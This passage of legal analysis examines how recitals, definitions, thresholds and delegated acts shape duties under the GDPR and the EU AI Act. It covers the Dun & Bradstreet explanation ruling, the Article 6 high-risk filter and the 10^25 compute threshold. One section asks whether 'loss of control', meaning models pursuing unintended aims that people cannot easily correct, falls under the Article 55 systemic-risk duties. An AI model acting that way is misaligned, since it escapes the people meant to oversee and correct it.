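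The negotiating history suggests the difference was deliberate. The Commission's 2012 proposal mentioned human intervention but no explanation. In 2014, Parliament put a right to an explanation into the article. The Council's June 2015 position mentioned an explanation only in the recital, and the final text followed the Council.

In a widely read 2016 paper, Goodman and Flaxman told computer scientists that the General Data Protection Regulation would effectively create a "right to explanation". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). They argued that a recital could not create the right, especially after the European Parliament had tried and failed to put it in an article.

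They also considered Article 15(1)(h), which lets people ask a company for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. They thought this covered how a system works in general, not why it reached a particular decision. Articles 13 and 14 use the same words for information that companies must provide when they collect data, before there is any decision to explain.

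Selbst and Powles answered in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that the GDPR's articles were enough to establish a right to explanation, so it mattered little where the word "explanation" appeared. They argued that the "meaningful information" the articles require must be meaningful to the person who receives it and help that person use other rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

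Another argument relied on the words "at least" in Article 22, which leave the list of safeguards open. A court could therefore treat an explanation as another suitable measure and cite recital 71 in support. *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* allows this kind of argument because the reading does not contradict the article.

The dispute that reached the Court of Justice began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth ten euros a month. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court found that the agency had given her neither meaningful information about the logic involved nor an adequate reason for withholding it. That decision was final, but the Vienna city authority declined to enforce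 it, and CK went back to court.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) entitles people like CK to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must let them understand which data the company used and how. Neither an algorithm nor a description of every step in the calculation is sufficient. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company invokes trade secrets, it must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

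The judges based their ruling on Article 15(1)(h). They reasoned that people request this information so that they can use their rights under Article 22 to express a view on the decision and contest it, which they cannot do without understanding the decision. Because each step of this argument depends on an article, it would still stand if lawmakers had deleted recital 71. Without Article 15(1)(h), recital 71 could not have supported an order against the company. Parliament had lost its amendment to the article on automated decisions, but much of what it wanted followed from the article on access to data. An earlier version of that article's phrase about "logic" appeared in the EU's 1995 data protection directive.

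Wachter and colleagues were therefore correct that the recital created no right to an explanation, but they read Article 15 more narrowly than the Court eventually did. The right may also give people less than its name suggests. SmarterArticles describes 2026 research in which three German researchers found that the most popular explanation methods cannot show a person whether a decision was wrong.

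### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The AI Act contains its own right to an explanation, this time in an article. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's position had included one. Parliament added it in 2023, and it survived the trilogue as Article 86. People can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies to decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and those affected consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

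Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR, as the Court now reads it, provides that right for decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 matters most when a human takes part in the decision, such as when a bank employee uses a credit score to decide whether to approve a loan.

Article 86 covers decisions taken "on the basis of" an AI system's output, but the accompanying recital 171 describes a decision "based mainly upon" it. Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant after looking at an AI ranking and interviewing her. The applicant can argue that the ranking was one basis of the decision. The employer can reply that the interview mattered more, so the decision was not based "mainly" on the ranking.

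Under *Nilsson*, the recital cannot take away a right that the article grants. But "on the basis of" is loose enough that a court could adopt the narrower meaning without clearly contradicting the text. The recital therefore gives the employer an argument it would not otherwise have, although the Act's aim of protecting fundamental rights favours the applicant.

The 2026 ban on non-consensual sexual images raises the same problem, because it says "reliably prevent" while its recital 12 says "sufficiently reduce". A provider can argue that no safeguard works every time, so "reliably prevent" means "sufficiently reduce" in practice. This argument fails if the system still regularly produces such images, because no ordinary reading of "reliably prevent" allows that.

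### General principles: from Article 4a to recital 27

In June 2023, Parliament proposed a new Article 4a with general principles for all AI systems, including those outside the high-risk category. Everyone covered by the Act "shall make their best efforts" to follow six principles:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
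- social and environmental well-being

The final Act has no such article. Most of the article's content is now in recital 27, which cites seven "non-binding ethical principles" developed in 2019 by an expert group the Commission appointed. These are the same six principles plus accountability. The recital encourages industry, researchers and standards bodies to take them into account "as appropriate".

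A duty on every developer and user of AI became an encouragement, but this was a smaller loss than it appears because Article 4a was weaker than its opening words. Its next paragraph let companies satisfy the principles for high-risk systems by meeting the Act's detailed requirements. For other systems, they could apply the principles through means such as technical standards and voluntary codes of conduct, "without creating new obligations under this Regulation". A company accused of ignoring fairness in a low-risk system could have cited that clause in its defence.

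The greater loss from moving the principles to Recital 27 was a less conspicuous duty that the recital doesn't contain. Parliament's text required the Commission and the AI Office to include the principles in their requests for technical standards. The duty fell on specific bodies, and anyone could check whether a request included the principles.

Some of the principles are binding elsewhere in the Act. Its articles on high-risk systems require human oversight, transparency, robustness and data governance, and would have done so with or without Article 4a. For all other systems, Article 95 lets companies adopt voluntary codes of conduct, which may draw on EU ethical guidelines.

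### Could a provider ignore loss of control?

For the most capable general-purpose models, the duty in Article 55 depends on how Article 3(65) defines "systemic risk". The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have an impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread across the value chain, the line of companies that build on a model.

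The definition names no particular danger, but Recital 110 lists many, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. It also lists risks that international approaches have identified, including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves, and harmful bias. The "unintended issues of control" in the same passage are the Act's nearest equivalent to what safety researchers call loss of control.

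If loss of control meets the definition, Article 55 requires a provider of such a model to act on it, whether or not any recital mentions it. In that case, a provider that did nothing could not defend itself by pointing out that the risk is mentioned only in a recital, which imposes no duty.

Loss of control probably meets the definition. A model that pursues aims its developers did not intend, and that people cannot easily correct, becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. The possible harm to safety and security is large, and a flaw in one model can affect every product built on it. The provider's best counterargument is that the harm is speculative and so not "reasonably foreseeable". But lawmakers recorded in the recital that international bodies had identified the risk, which helps the Commission argue that it is foreseeable.

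Harmful bias is a harder case, even though recital 110 names it too. Small and old models can be biased, so a provider could argue that bias is not "specific to" the most advanced capabilities. The Commission could answer that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, according to the same recital, and that bias in a model used by hundreds of millions of people is a different problem from bias in a small one. If the Court found that "specific" clearly excludes risks that ordinary models share, *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* would prevent the Commission from using the recital to include them.

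Article 55 covers "possible" systemic risks, so a provider should at least examine a danger that the lawmakers named before concluding that it falls outside the definition. A reasoned conclusion may be lawful even if the Commission disagrees, but a safety file that never mentions loss of control would be hard to defend. The voluntary code of practice for these models removes much of the doubt for its signatories by listing loss of control among the risks they must address.

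### The Bulgarian references

On 25 November 2024, the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria asked the Court of Justice what two of the AI Act's recitals require. National courts can refer questions about EU law to the Court of Justice and then decide the case themselves in light of its answer. This was the first reference on the AI Act, according to Parsa (2025) in *L’intelligence artificielle et protection du consommateur*.

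The telecoms company Yettel Bulgaria sued a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision Making* (2025), the customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees fell under Article 86. The sixth of the 17 questions in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) is whether recitals 7 and 8, together with Article 95 and a consumer rights directive, mean that a company using automated decisions in consumer contracts must involve lawyers or senior judicial officers "with high moral and ethical standards".

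The provisions it cites offer little support for such a duty. Recital 7 calls for rules on high-risk systems that take account of the EU's ethics guidelines, and recital 8 refers to a human-centric approach to AI. Neither mentions lawyers or judges. Article 95 covers voluntary codes, so it cannot create the duty either. If the Court answers the question, it could do so in a few lines by citing *Nilsson*.

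It may never reach that point. Article 86 did not yet apply when the Bulgarian court asked, and calculating phone bills is not among the high-risk uses in Annex III. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (May 2026), Smith treated the case as still undecided and thought its reliance on Article 86 could not succeed, at least for the time being. The Bulgarian court had sent a further reference in the same dispute in July 2025. The Court of Justice rejected it as manifestly inadmissible on 18 December 2025 because the Bulgarian judges had not sufficiently explained why they needed an answer or how the EU rules related to national law (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026). That order did not decide the earlier reference.

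In another reference from Sofia, a recital is more likely to affect the outcome. A court expert in a dispute between two insurers used software to help prepare a report, and the Bulgarian court asked whether the software counts as a high-risk system. Annex III covers systems intended for use "by a judicial authority or on their behalf" in researching and interpreting facts and law. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which lists the case as pending, concludes that on a literal reading the expert's software falls outside the category. But recital 61 explains the category by the risk of bias, error and opacity, which is much the same whether the expert or the judge runs the software.

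A court could follow the recital only if the annex's wording allowed the wider meaning. The phrase "on their behalf" might cover an expert whom the court appointed. It would be harder to apply the phrase to software whose maker never intended it for court work, because the annex's coverage also depends on the system's intended use.

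## Definitions, thresholds and exemptions that decide who is covered

If a court expert's software falls outside Annex III of the AI Act, its maker owes none of the duties for high-risk systems, however firmly they are worded. Definitions and exemptions have this effect throughout the Act. Negotiators can therefore release an industry from a duty by changing the definition of who owes it, without rewording the duty itself.

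### Article 6, from a list to a filter

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified systems for sensitive uses in one sentence, which said that those on the Annex III list "shall also be considered high-risk". A regulator had to prove only that a system was meant for a listed use. The rule was easy to apply but broad. It classified software that sorted job applications by document type as high-risk, along with software that rejected applicants.

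Parliament and the Council both wanted to exclude harmless systems from the high-risk category, but they drafted different tests, which appear in the four-column table that the Council of the EU circulated in September 2023. The Council's text treated a listed system as high-risk "unless" its output was "purely accessory" to the decision and therefore unlikely to lead to a significant risk, while Parliament's treated it as high-risk "if" it posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights.

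The choice between "if" and "unless" affects who has to prove what. On the most natural reading of Parliament's text, an authority would have had to show both a listed use and a significant risk. Under the Council's text, the authority would have had to show only the listed use, leaving the provider to show that the exception applied.

Parliament made up for this with a stricter procedure. Providers that thought their system harmless had to send the national authority a reasoned notification, and the authority had three months to object. A provider that misclassified its system and sold it before the three months ended faced a fine. The Council had no such procedure and left the meaning of "purely accessory" to a later Commission act.

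The Presidency's compromise of September 2023 took the Council's structure, which it called a "rule-exception approach". Listed systems were high-risk by default, but a provider could exempt its own system if it met one of three conditions:

- It performed a narrow procedural task "of low complexity".
- It confirmed or improved an accessory factor in a human assessment without replacing the assessment.
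- It performed a preparatory task for such an assessment.

Systems that profile people could never qualify for the exemption. Instead of meeting Parliament's notification requirement, providers had to document their reasoning, register the system in an EU database and accept later checks. According to the Presidency, the main remaining difference was that Parliament wanted looser conditions to give providers more freedom in classifying their systems.

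Negotiators discussed this compromise at the trilogue of 2 and 3 October, but the Council of the EU recorded two weeks later that the talks "proved inconclusive". Meanwhile, Parliament's own lawyers had raised objections. A news report reposted in APDC's *AI Act* (2023) mentions "a contrary legal opinion". According to *The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'* (2023), Schmalenberger asked for a copy and Parliament replied that its Legal Service had issued no formal opinion. There was only a "non-paper" (an informal discussion document) of 13 October on Articles 6 and 7 and Annex III, which Parliament then published.

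The filter lets the company that would have to meet the high-risk requirements decide first whether they apply, and words like "narrow" and "preparatory" leave much room for argument. But neither a non-paper nor a formal opinion binds negotiators, and Parliament's lead members kept the filter despite these weaknesses. Digital Watch's *EU's AI Act* reports that their revised text also covered systems that identify patterns in decisions, and that it let authorities fine providers for misclassification. By 26 October the three institutions had agreed on the wording of Article 6, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023).

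### Who decides, and how a regulator can object

Under the final Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk where it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies if the provider intends the system to do any one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of an activity that a person has already completed
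- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment in one of the listed areas

The text no longer includes the words "of low complexity", which helps providers, but it keeps the bar on profiling. Profiling has its GDPR meaning, the automated use of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their performance at work, health or behaviour.

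Under the September draft, a system that met one of the conditions posed no significant risk by definition. The final text is less clear because it sets out the general test about risk and then provides that this test "shall apply" where a system meets one of the conditions. A provider can argue that meeting a condition is enough, while an authority can argue that the system must also pass the general test, so that a "preparatory" tool that in practice settles most cases remains high-risk. Both readings seem tenable, and no court has yet chosen between them.

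The provider makes the first decision, and nobody has to approve it. Article 6(4) requires the provider to document its assessment before it supplies the system, to register the system, and to give the documentation to any authority that asks for it.

An authority can contest the exemption under Article 80, which grew out of Article 65a of the September draft. If it has sufficient reason to think that the system is high-risk, it must evaluate the system. If the evaluation confirms this, it must order the provider to comply by a deadline, and a provider that misses the deadline can be fined. Fining a provider for the misclassification itself is harder, because the authority must establish that the provider misclassified the system "to circumvent" the requirements, as the draft put it. A provider that made an honest mistake and corrects it in time therefore has a good defence.

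Parliament's 2023 version would have made fines easier to impose because it required no proof of motive. It would also have obliged authorities to read every notification within three months, and an understaffed authority would probably have let many pass.

### A CV-sorting tool under four texts

Suppose a company sells two versions of its hiring software. The basic version copies names, dates and qualifications from CVs into a table and removes duplicates. The ranking version also scores applicants by how well they are likely to do the job.

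| Text | Basic version | Ranking version | First decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | High-risk | High-risk | None needed, since the list settles it |
| Council, 2022 | Probably exempt as "purely accessory" | Open to argument if a recruiter makes the final choice | Provider |
| Parliament, 2023 | Probably exempt | High-risk if it poses a significant risk | Provider, subject to objection within three months |
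| Final Act, 2024 | Probably exempt as a narrow procedural task | High-risk, because it profiles applicants | Provider, with documentation and registration |

For hiring software, the sentence on profiling matters more than the four conditions. Without it, the seller of the ranking version could claim an exemption by arguing that the score is a preparatory step and that a recruiter reads it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, would block several other ways of avoiding high-risk classification. They are not binding, but they show how the Commission reads Article 6. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists turning unstructured data into structured data and detecting duplicates among the narrow procedural tasks. A basic system that does only this fits that category,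 but one that ranks or scores goes further. A tool that looks for departures from an employer's past hiring decisions may qualify for an exemption, but loses it if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

The seller might require a recruiter to confirm every score, but under the draft a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). High-risk systems must already have human oversight, so it would be odd if adding it removed the label. Splitting the software into separate extraction, scoring and sorting modules would not exempt it either. According to Freshfields, the draft treats modules as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person.

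The seller also cannot rely on terms of service that forbid use in hiring if its advertising promotes that use. The European Commission's draft goes further for general-purpose systems. If a provider presents an assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the assistant's intended purpose. A provider could contest this because the Act defines intended purpose as the use "intended by the provider", as specified in the provider's own materials, and not mentioning hiring is not quite the same as intending the assistant to be used for it.

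An employer that sets up a general-purpose AI assistant to rank job applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the system's purpose. The original provider must then supply information and technical help, unless it clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. Such a clause can therefore relieve the original provider of this duty even where it would not have prevented the system from being classified as high-risk.

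Business groups fear that the draft guidelines bring more systems under the high-risk label, MLex reports. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, warned that several examples could lead to inconsistent application, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*. The law firm McCann FitzGerald concludes in *Employment Spotlight* that the filter "offers limited relief" to employers. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists the guidelines as a draft on a page that already gives the postponed application dates. *Draft high risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the target for a final version.

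### The 2026 changes to registration and "safety component"

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop the registration duty for systems that providers had exempted. Providers would still have had to document their assessment and produce it on request. The proposal failed. Recital 22 of the amending regulation, in the text of the European Parliament and Council, calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", though the amendment reduces the information providers must enter.

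Registration matters because an authority can only request documentation for a system it knows about. The September 2023 draft required each entry to name the provider and the system, describe the system's purpose, identify the exemption condition the provider relied on and summarise the grounds. An official could search these entries for hiring tools and pick out the doubtful ones. Without the entries, authorities could still have contested exemptions under the Act, but they would have depended largely on complaints and press reports to find cases.

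Lawmakers did narrow the other route into the high-risk category, which covers AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. An AI component of such a product is high-risk only if it is a "safety component" and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment (a check by an outside body). The 2024 definition of a safety component covered components that fulfil a "safety function" and components whose failure endangers people or property. It did not explain "safety function".

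Under the amended definition, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. The provider determines that purpose, so it gains some control over the classification. The exclusion of convenience and efficiency features also tends to give the provider some control.

The amendment narrows the definition of a safety component less than it appears to, because a component still qualifies, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger health and safety. Freshfields takes an example from the draft guidelines, software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. Its purpose is to save energy, but it would remain a safety component after the amendment because a fault could cause an explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning.

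Coverage is less certain when a feature endangers only property. The definition mentions "persons or property", but the new sentence that restores coverage of dangerous efficiency features mentions only "health and safety". The maker of an optimiser that could wreck a boiler without hurting anyone can now argue that the optimiser is not covered.

Two less noticeable changes may exclude more products. An outside check no longer counts if the product needs it solely for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. Lawmakers also moved the EU's machinery law from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where only a few of the Act's articles apply. This move did not require changing any of the high-risk requirements, but they no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the machinery law.

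### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so belongs in the systemic-risk class, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer).

A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations needed to train a model by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold of 10^25. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25, which exceeds the threshold. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

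The compromise proposal that the Council of the EU circulated on 28 November 2023, eight days before the last trilogue began, set the training-compute presumption at 10^26, ten times the final figure. It also presumed that a model had a significant market impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. The final Act keeps the business-user figure only as one of the criteria the Commission considers when it designates models on its own initiative. The Act also counts the "cumulative" computation used for training, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by dividing training into stages.

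A provider whose model crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission rejects arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated, and the model remains classified as having systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The threshold therefore determines whether the provider has to make the case for excluding a model or the Commission has to make the case for including it. California and New York instead put a compute figure into the definition itself.

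A fixed numerical threshold lets a developer work out before training whether it will have to notify, and lets an official check the answer against records. Capability tests come later and invite disputes about which tests count.

Training computation is only a rough proxy for capability, and it gets rougher with time. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same performance. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or let a model reason for longer when someone uses it, which adds no training computation. Capable models can therefore fall below a threshold based on training computation.

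The threshold also increasingly captures models that lack high-impact capabilities. Those capabilities are judged against the most advanced models, which keep improving, while the threshold stays the same until the Commission amends it. A model trained with slightly more than 10^25 operations may have been near the frontier in 2023 and far behind it three years later, which gives its provider a better argument for an exemption. The threshold works reasonably well as a trigger for notification, but as a measure of danger it depends on the Commission correcting it in both directions.

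### Models used only inside a company

A model can far exceed the threshold and still fall outside the Act if its developer never places it on the market, because a developer becomes a model's "provider" only by doing so. The Act defines "placing on the market" as first making a model available in the EU, and "making available" as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free.

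The EU AI Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release.

Suppose a developer trains a very capable model, keeps it inside the company, and uses it to write code and run experiments for the next model. On a narrow reading, the developer has supplied nothing to anyone, so it is not a provider and has no duties under Article 55.

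The rules for AI systems support this reading. A company that builds a ranking tool for its own hiring falls under the Act because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. Lawmakers knew how to cover internal use, but the final definition of putting into service mentions only systems. The Council of the EU draft of November 2023 also applied the phrase to models, in the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The final Article 55 refers instead to risks from the "development", placing on the market or use of a model.

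A broader reading relies on recital 97, which would exempt a company's own model from these duties when the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This suggests that other internal uses count. The Commission took that view in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, which treat internal use as placing the model on the market if it is essential to a product or affects people's rights in the EU. Supporters can also cite the word "development" in Article 55, since a duty to deal with risks from development makes little sense if it begins only at release.

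The narrow reading seems stronger for a model that the developer never releases. "Development" describes the source of a risk, but the duty falls only on providers, and under *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* a recital cannot give "supply" a meaning the word does not allow. The broad reading is more persuasive where a public product uses an internal model, for example to screen every request to a commercial chatbot, because customers then receive the model's output.

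The coding model falls between these cases. Its developer could argue that the model is not essential to any product because human programmers could do the same work, only more slowly. The Commission could reply that the company no longer builds its products without the model.

Coverage may also depend on what counts as a new model. Under the July 2025 guidelines, later versions that a provider develops from the same initial large training run belong to the same model. If the company already sells one version, its duties extend to a stronger internal version from that run. A fresh training run produces a new model, and on the narrow reading the company could use that model internally for years before Article 55 applied to it.

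## Duties left to later acts of the executive

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold and add uses to the high-risk list in Annex III without a new law. It must also write the AI requirements that will apply to machinery. In each case, Parliament and the Council settled part of the matter and left the rest to a later act of the Commission, the EU's executive. Until that act exists, a duty may be incomplete or may not exist at all.

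### Delegated acts

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law can give the Commission the power to supplement it or to amend its non-essential parts. The Commission does this by delegated act. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. The AI Act follows the standard clauses in the drafting handbook of the European Parliament, Council and Commission, which work like this:

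1. The Commission drafts the act and consults experts from every member state. Experts from Parliament and the Council receive the same documents and can attend the meetings.
2. The Commission adopts the act and sends it to Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. Either institution can block the act, but neither can amend it. Under the AI Act they have three months, which either can extend by another three.
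4. If neither objects, the act enters into force.

Parliament can block an act by a majority of all its members (361 of 720), and the Council can block one by a qualified majority of governments. Missing the vote in Parliament therefore has the same effect as voting to let the Commission's act stand.

The European Parliament or the Council can revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts under the AI Act at any time, though acts already in force remain valid. Most of these delegations run for five years from 1 August 2024, then renew automatically unless either institution objects at least three months before the period ends.

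The treaty reserves the "essential elements" of a subject for the law itself. In a 2012 judgment on patrols at the EU's sea borders, the Court of Justice held that a rule is essential if adopting it requires political choices that belong to the legislature. In 2018, in a case brought by the vacuum-cleaner maker Dyson, the General Court annulled a Commission delegated act because it disregarded an essential element of a directive. The directive required energy labels to inform buyers about consumption during use, but the delegated act had manufacturers test their cleaners with an empty dust container.

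This rule helps explain which decisions the AI Act delegates to the Commission. The Commission cannot add to the prohibited practices in Article 5, so the 2026 ban on non-consensual sexual images needed a full legislative procedure. It can add a high-risk use only within the eight areas listed in Annex III, and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the existing uses. Making AI companions for children a new high-risk area, for example, would require amending the Act. The Commission can change the compute threshold, but setting it so high that no model ever reached it would probably be unlawful, because Article 55 would then apply to almost no providers.

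The table lists the Act's main delegations. Article 97 contains the procedure for all of them. The Commission appears not to have used any of these powers by late 2026.

| Provision | What the Commission can change | Power or duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(13), added in 2026 | Relieve products of AI Act requirements that their own safety laws already cover | Duty, by 2 August 2027 |
| Article 6(6) and (7) | Add, modify or delete the conditions for escaping the high-risk label | Power to add or modify; duty to delete where the evidence requires it |
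| Article 7(1) and (3) | Add, modify or remove uses in Annex III | Power |
| Article 51(3) | Change the compute threshold; add benchmarks and indicators | Duty, but only "when necessary" |
| Article 52(4) | Update the criteria for designating models with systemic risk | Power |
| Article 53(5) and (6) | Specify how providers measure what they document; amend the lists of required documentation | Power |

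### Implementing acts

Article 291 of the treaty makes member states responsible by default for carrying out EU law. Where a law needs uniform conditions across the EU, it can let the Commission set them by implementing act. Such an act cannot change even minor parts of the law.

A committee of member-state officials, chaired by the Commission, votes on the draft. Under the procedure that the AI Act normally uses, the Commission must adopt a draft that a qualified majority supports. It may not adopt one that a qualified majority rejects, unless it wins an appeal before a higher-level committee. If there is no qualified majority either way, the Commission may usually adopt the draft, but not if it concerns the protection of human health or safety. Parliament cannot veto a draft. If it objects that the draft goes beyond the power granted in the law, the Commission must reconsider but may still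 adopt it.

The Commission has used these powers. In March 2025 it adopted an implementing act to set up the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. In 2026 it drafted another on how the AI Office will conduct proceedings against providers of AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, commented on the draft in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

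The choice between implementing and delegated acts decides who can stop the Commission. During the 2026 negotiations, the Council offered a mechanism to relieve products of AI Act requirements that other safety laws already impose. The Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2026), a note of 30 April, first proposes that the Commission "is empowered to adopt implementing acts". That wording would have let the Commission do nothing and given control to a committee of national officials. A fallback version in the same note would have required the Commission to act: "By 2 August 2027 the Commission shall adopt implementing acts". The agreed text, in the Council of the European Union's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026) two weeks later, refers to delegated acts instead, which gave Parliament a veto.

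### What follows if the Commission does nothing

The handbook offers drafters a choice between "shall adopt" and "is empowered to adopt". If the law only empowers the Commission to act, the Commission can leave the power unused indefinitely without breaching the law.

If the law requires the Commission to act by a set date and it doesn't, a member state or another EU institution can bring an action for failure to act under Article 265 of the treaty. The challenger must first call on the Commission to act, then wait two months. If the challenger wins, the court declares that the Commission broke the law, and the Commission must comply with the judgment. But the court cannot write the missing act or fine the Commission for the delay.

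Sweden brought such a case over hormone-disrupting chemicals. Under an EU regulation on biocides (products such as disinfectants and insect repellents), these chemicals could not, in principle, be approved. The regulation left the criteria for identifying them to delegated acts, which the Commission had to adopt by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, and Sweden sued in July 2014. The Council of the European Union's *Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2016) records that the Council, which would have had the power to veto the missing act, intervened on Sweden's side.

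The Commission argued that its draft criteria had drawn heavy criticism in the summer of 2013 and that it needed to assess the impact of the alternatives. The General Court of the European Union found neither point relevant, according to its press release *Judgment in Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2015). It held that the duty was "clear, precise and unconditional" and that nothing in the regulation made it depend on an impact assessment. The court added that lawmakers had already struck the balance between the internal market and health protection, and that the Commission could not reopen it. Roger (2017), in *Endocrine Disrupting Chemical Wars*, called the failure to act obvious and thought the reasoning mattered more than the result.

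After Sweden's victory, the Commission took until September 2017 to adopt the criteria, which applied from June 2018, four and a half years after the deadline. The delay did less damage than it might have because the regulation contained a fallback. Until the criteria were in place, authorities had to treat as hormone-disrupting any substance suspected of both causing cancer and harming reproduction.

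The dated duty in the new Article 2(13) of the AI Act is less firm than the one in the biocides case. The Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts by 2 August 2027, but these can relieve companies of a requirement only where another EU law gives equivalent protection. If the Commission finds no such law, it can argue that it has nothing to adopt. Missing the deadline would also leave the AI Act's requirements fully in place, which would hurt the companies hoping for relief but not the people the requirements protect.

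### Guidelines and the missed deadline

The Commission also publishes guidelines explaining how it reads a law. It can issue them without a veto period or a committee vote, and they do not bind companies or courts. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but expects national authorities to follow the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems.

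National authorities do not have to follow the Commission's guidelines. In 2012, in a case between Expedia and the French competition authority, the Court of Justice held that a Commission notice on minor agreements between companies did not bind national authorities. Under settled case law, however, the Commission itself must give reasons if it departs from its own published guidelines, because companies are entitled to equal treatment. A provider that follows the guidelines on general-purpose models therefore has a fairly good defence against the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. A provider of hiring software has a weaker defence because a national authority supervises it.

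Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification, with a comprehensive list of examples, "no later than 2 February 2026", as quoted in Hyperight's *European Commission Misses Legal Deadline for AI Act Classification Guidelines*. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, senior Commission official Renate Nikolay suggested a week before the deadline that the guidelines would be late because they had to provide legal certainty. CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance* reported that the Commission then postponed them a second time. The draft came out in May, and Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* described the guidance as long sought.

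When the European Parliament and Council amended the Act in July, they postponed the rest of the rules on classifying high-risk systems but expressly excepted Article 6(5) and left its deadline unchanged. Article 6(5) therefore began to apply on 2 August 2026, six months after that deadline. A member state could in principle sue the Commission for the delay, but a company could not, because Article 265 does not let private parties complain about missing recommendations or opinions.

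The Commission was late in issuing its guidelines, and this helped to postpone binding duties for companies even though the guidelines themselves are not binding. Recital 40 of the amending regulation includes late "alternative guidance" among the reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

The same amendment turned one planned binding act into guidance. The 2024 text required the Commission to adopt an implementing act by 2 February 2026 with a template for providers' plans for monitoring high-risk systems after sale. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers still have to monitor their systems, but an authority can no longer treat a departure from the template as a breach. Lawmakers also dropped the Commission's power to approve codes of practice by implementing act.

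### Machinery: from Section A to Section B

Until July 2026, machinery was listed in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in that section, alongside each product's own safety law. Machinery then moved to Section B, which includes cars and aircraft. For Section B products, the Commission has to add corresponding requirements to the products' own rules.

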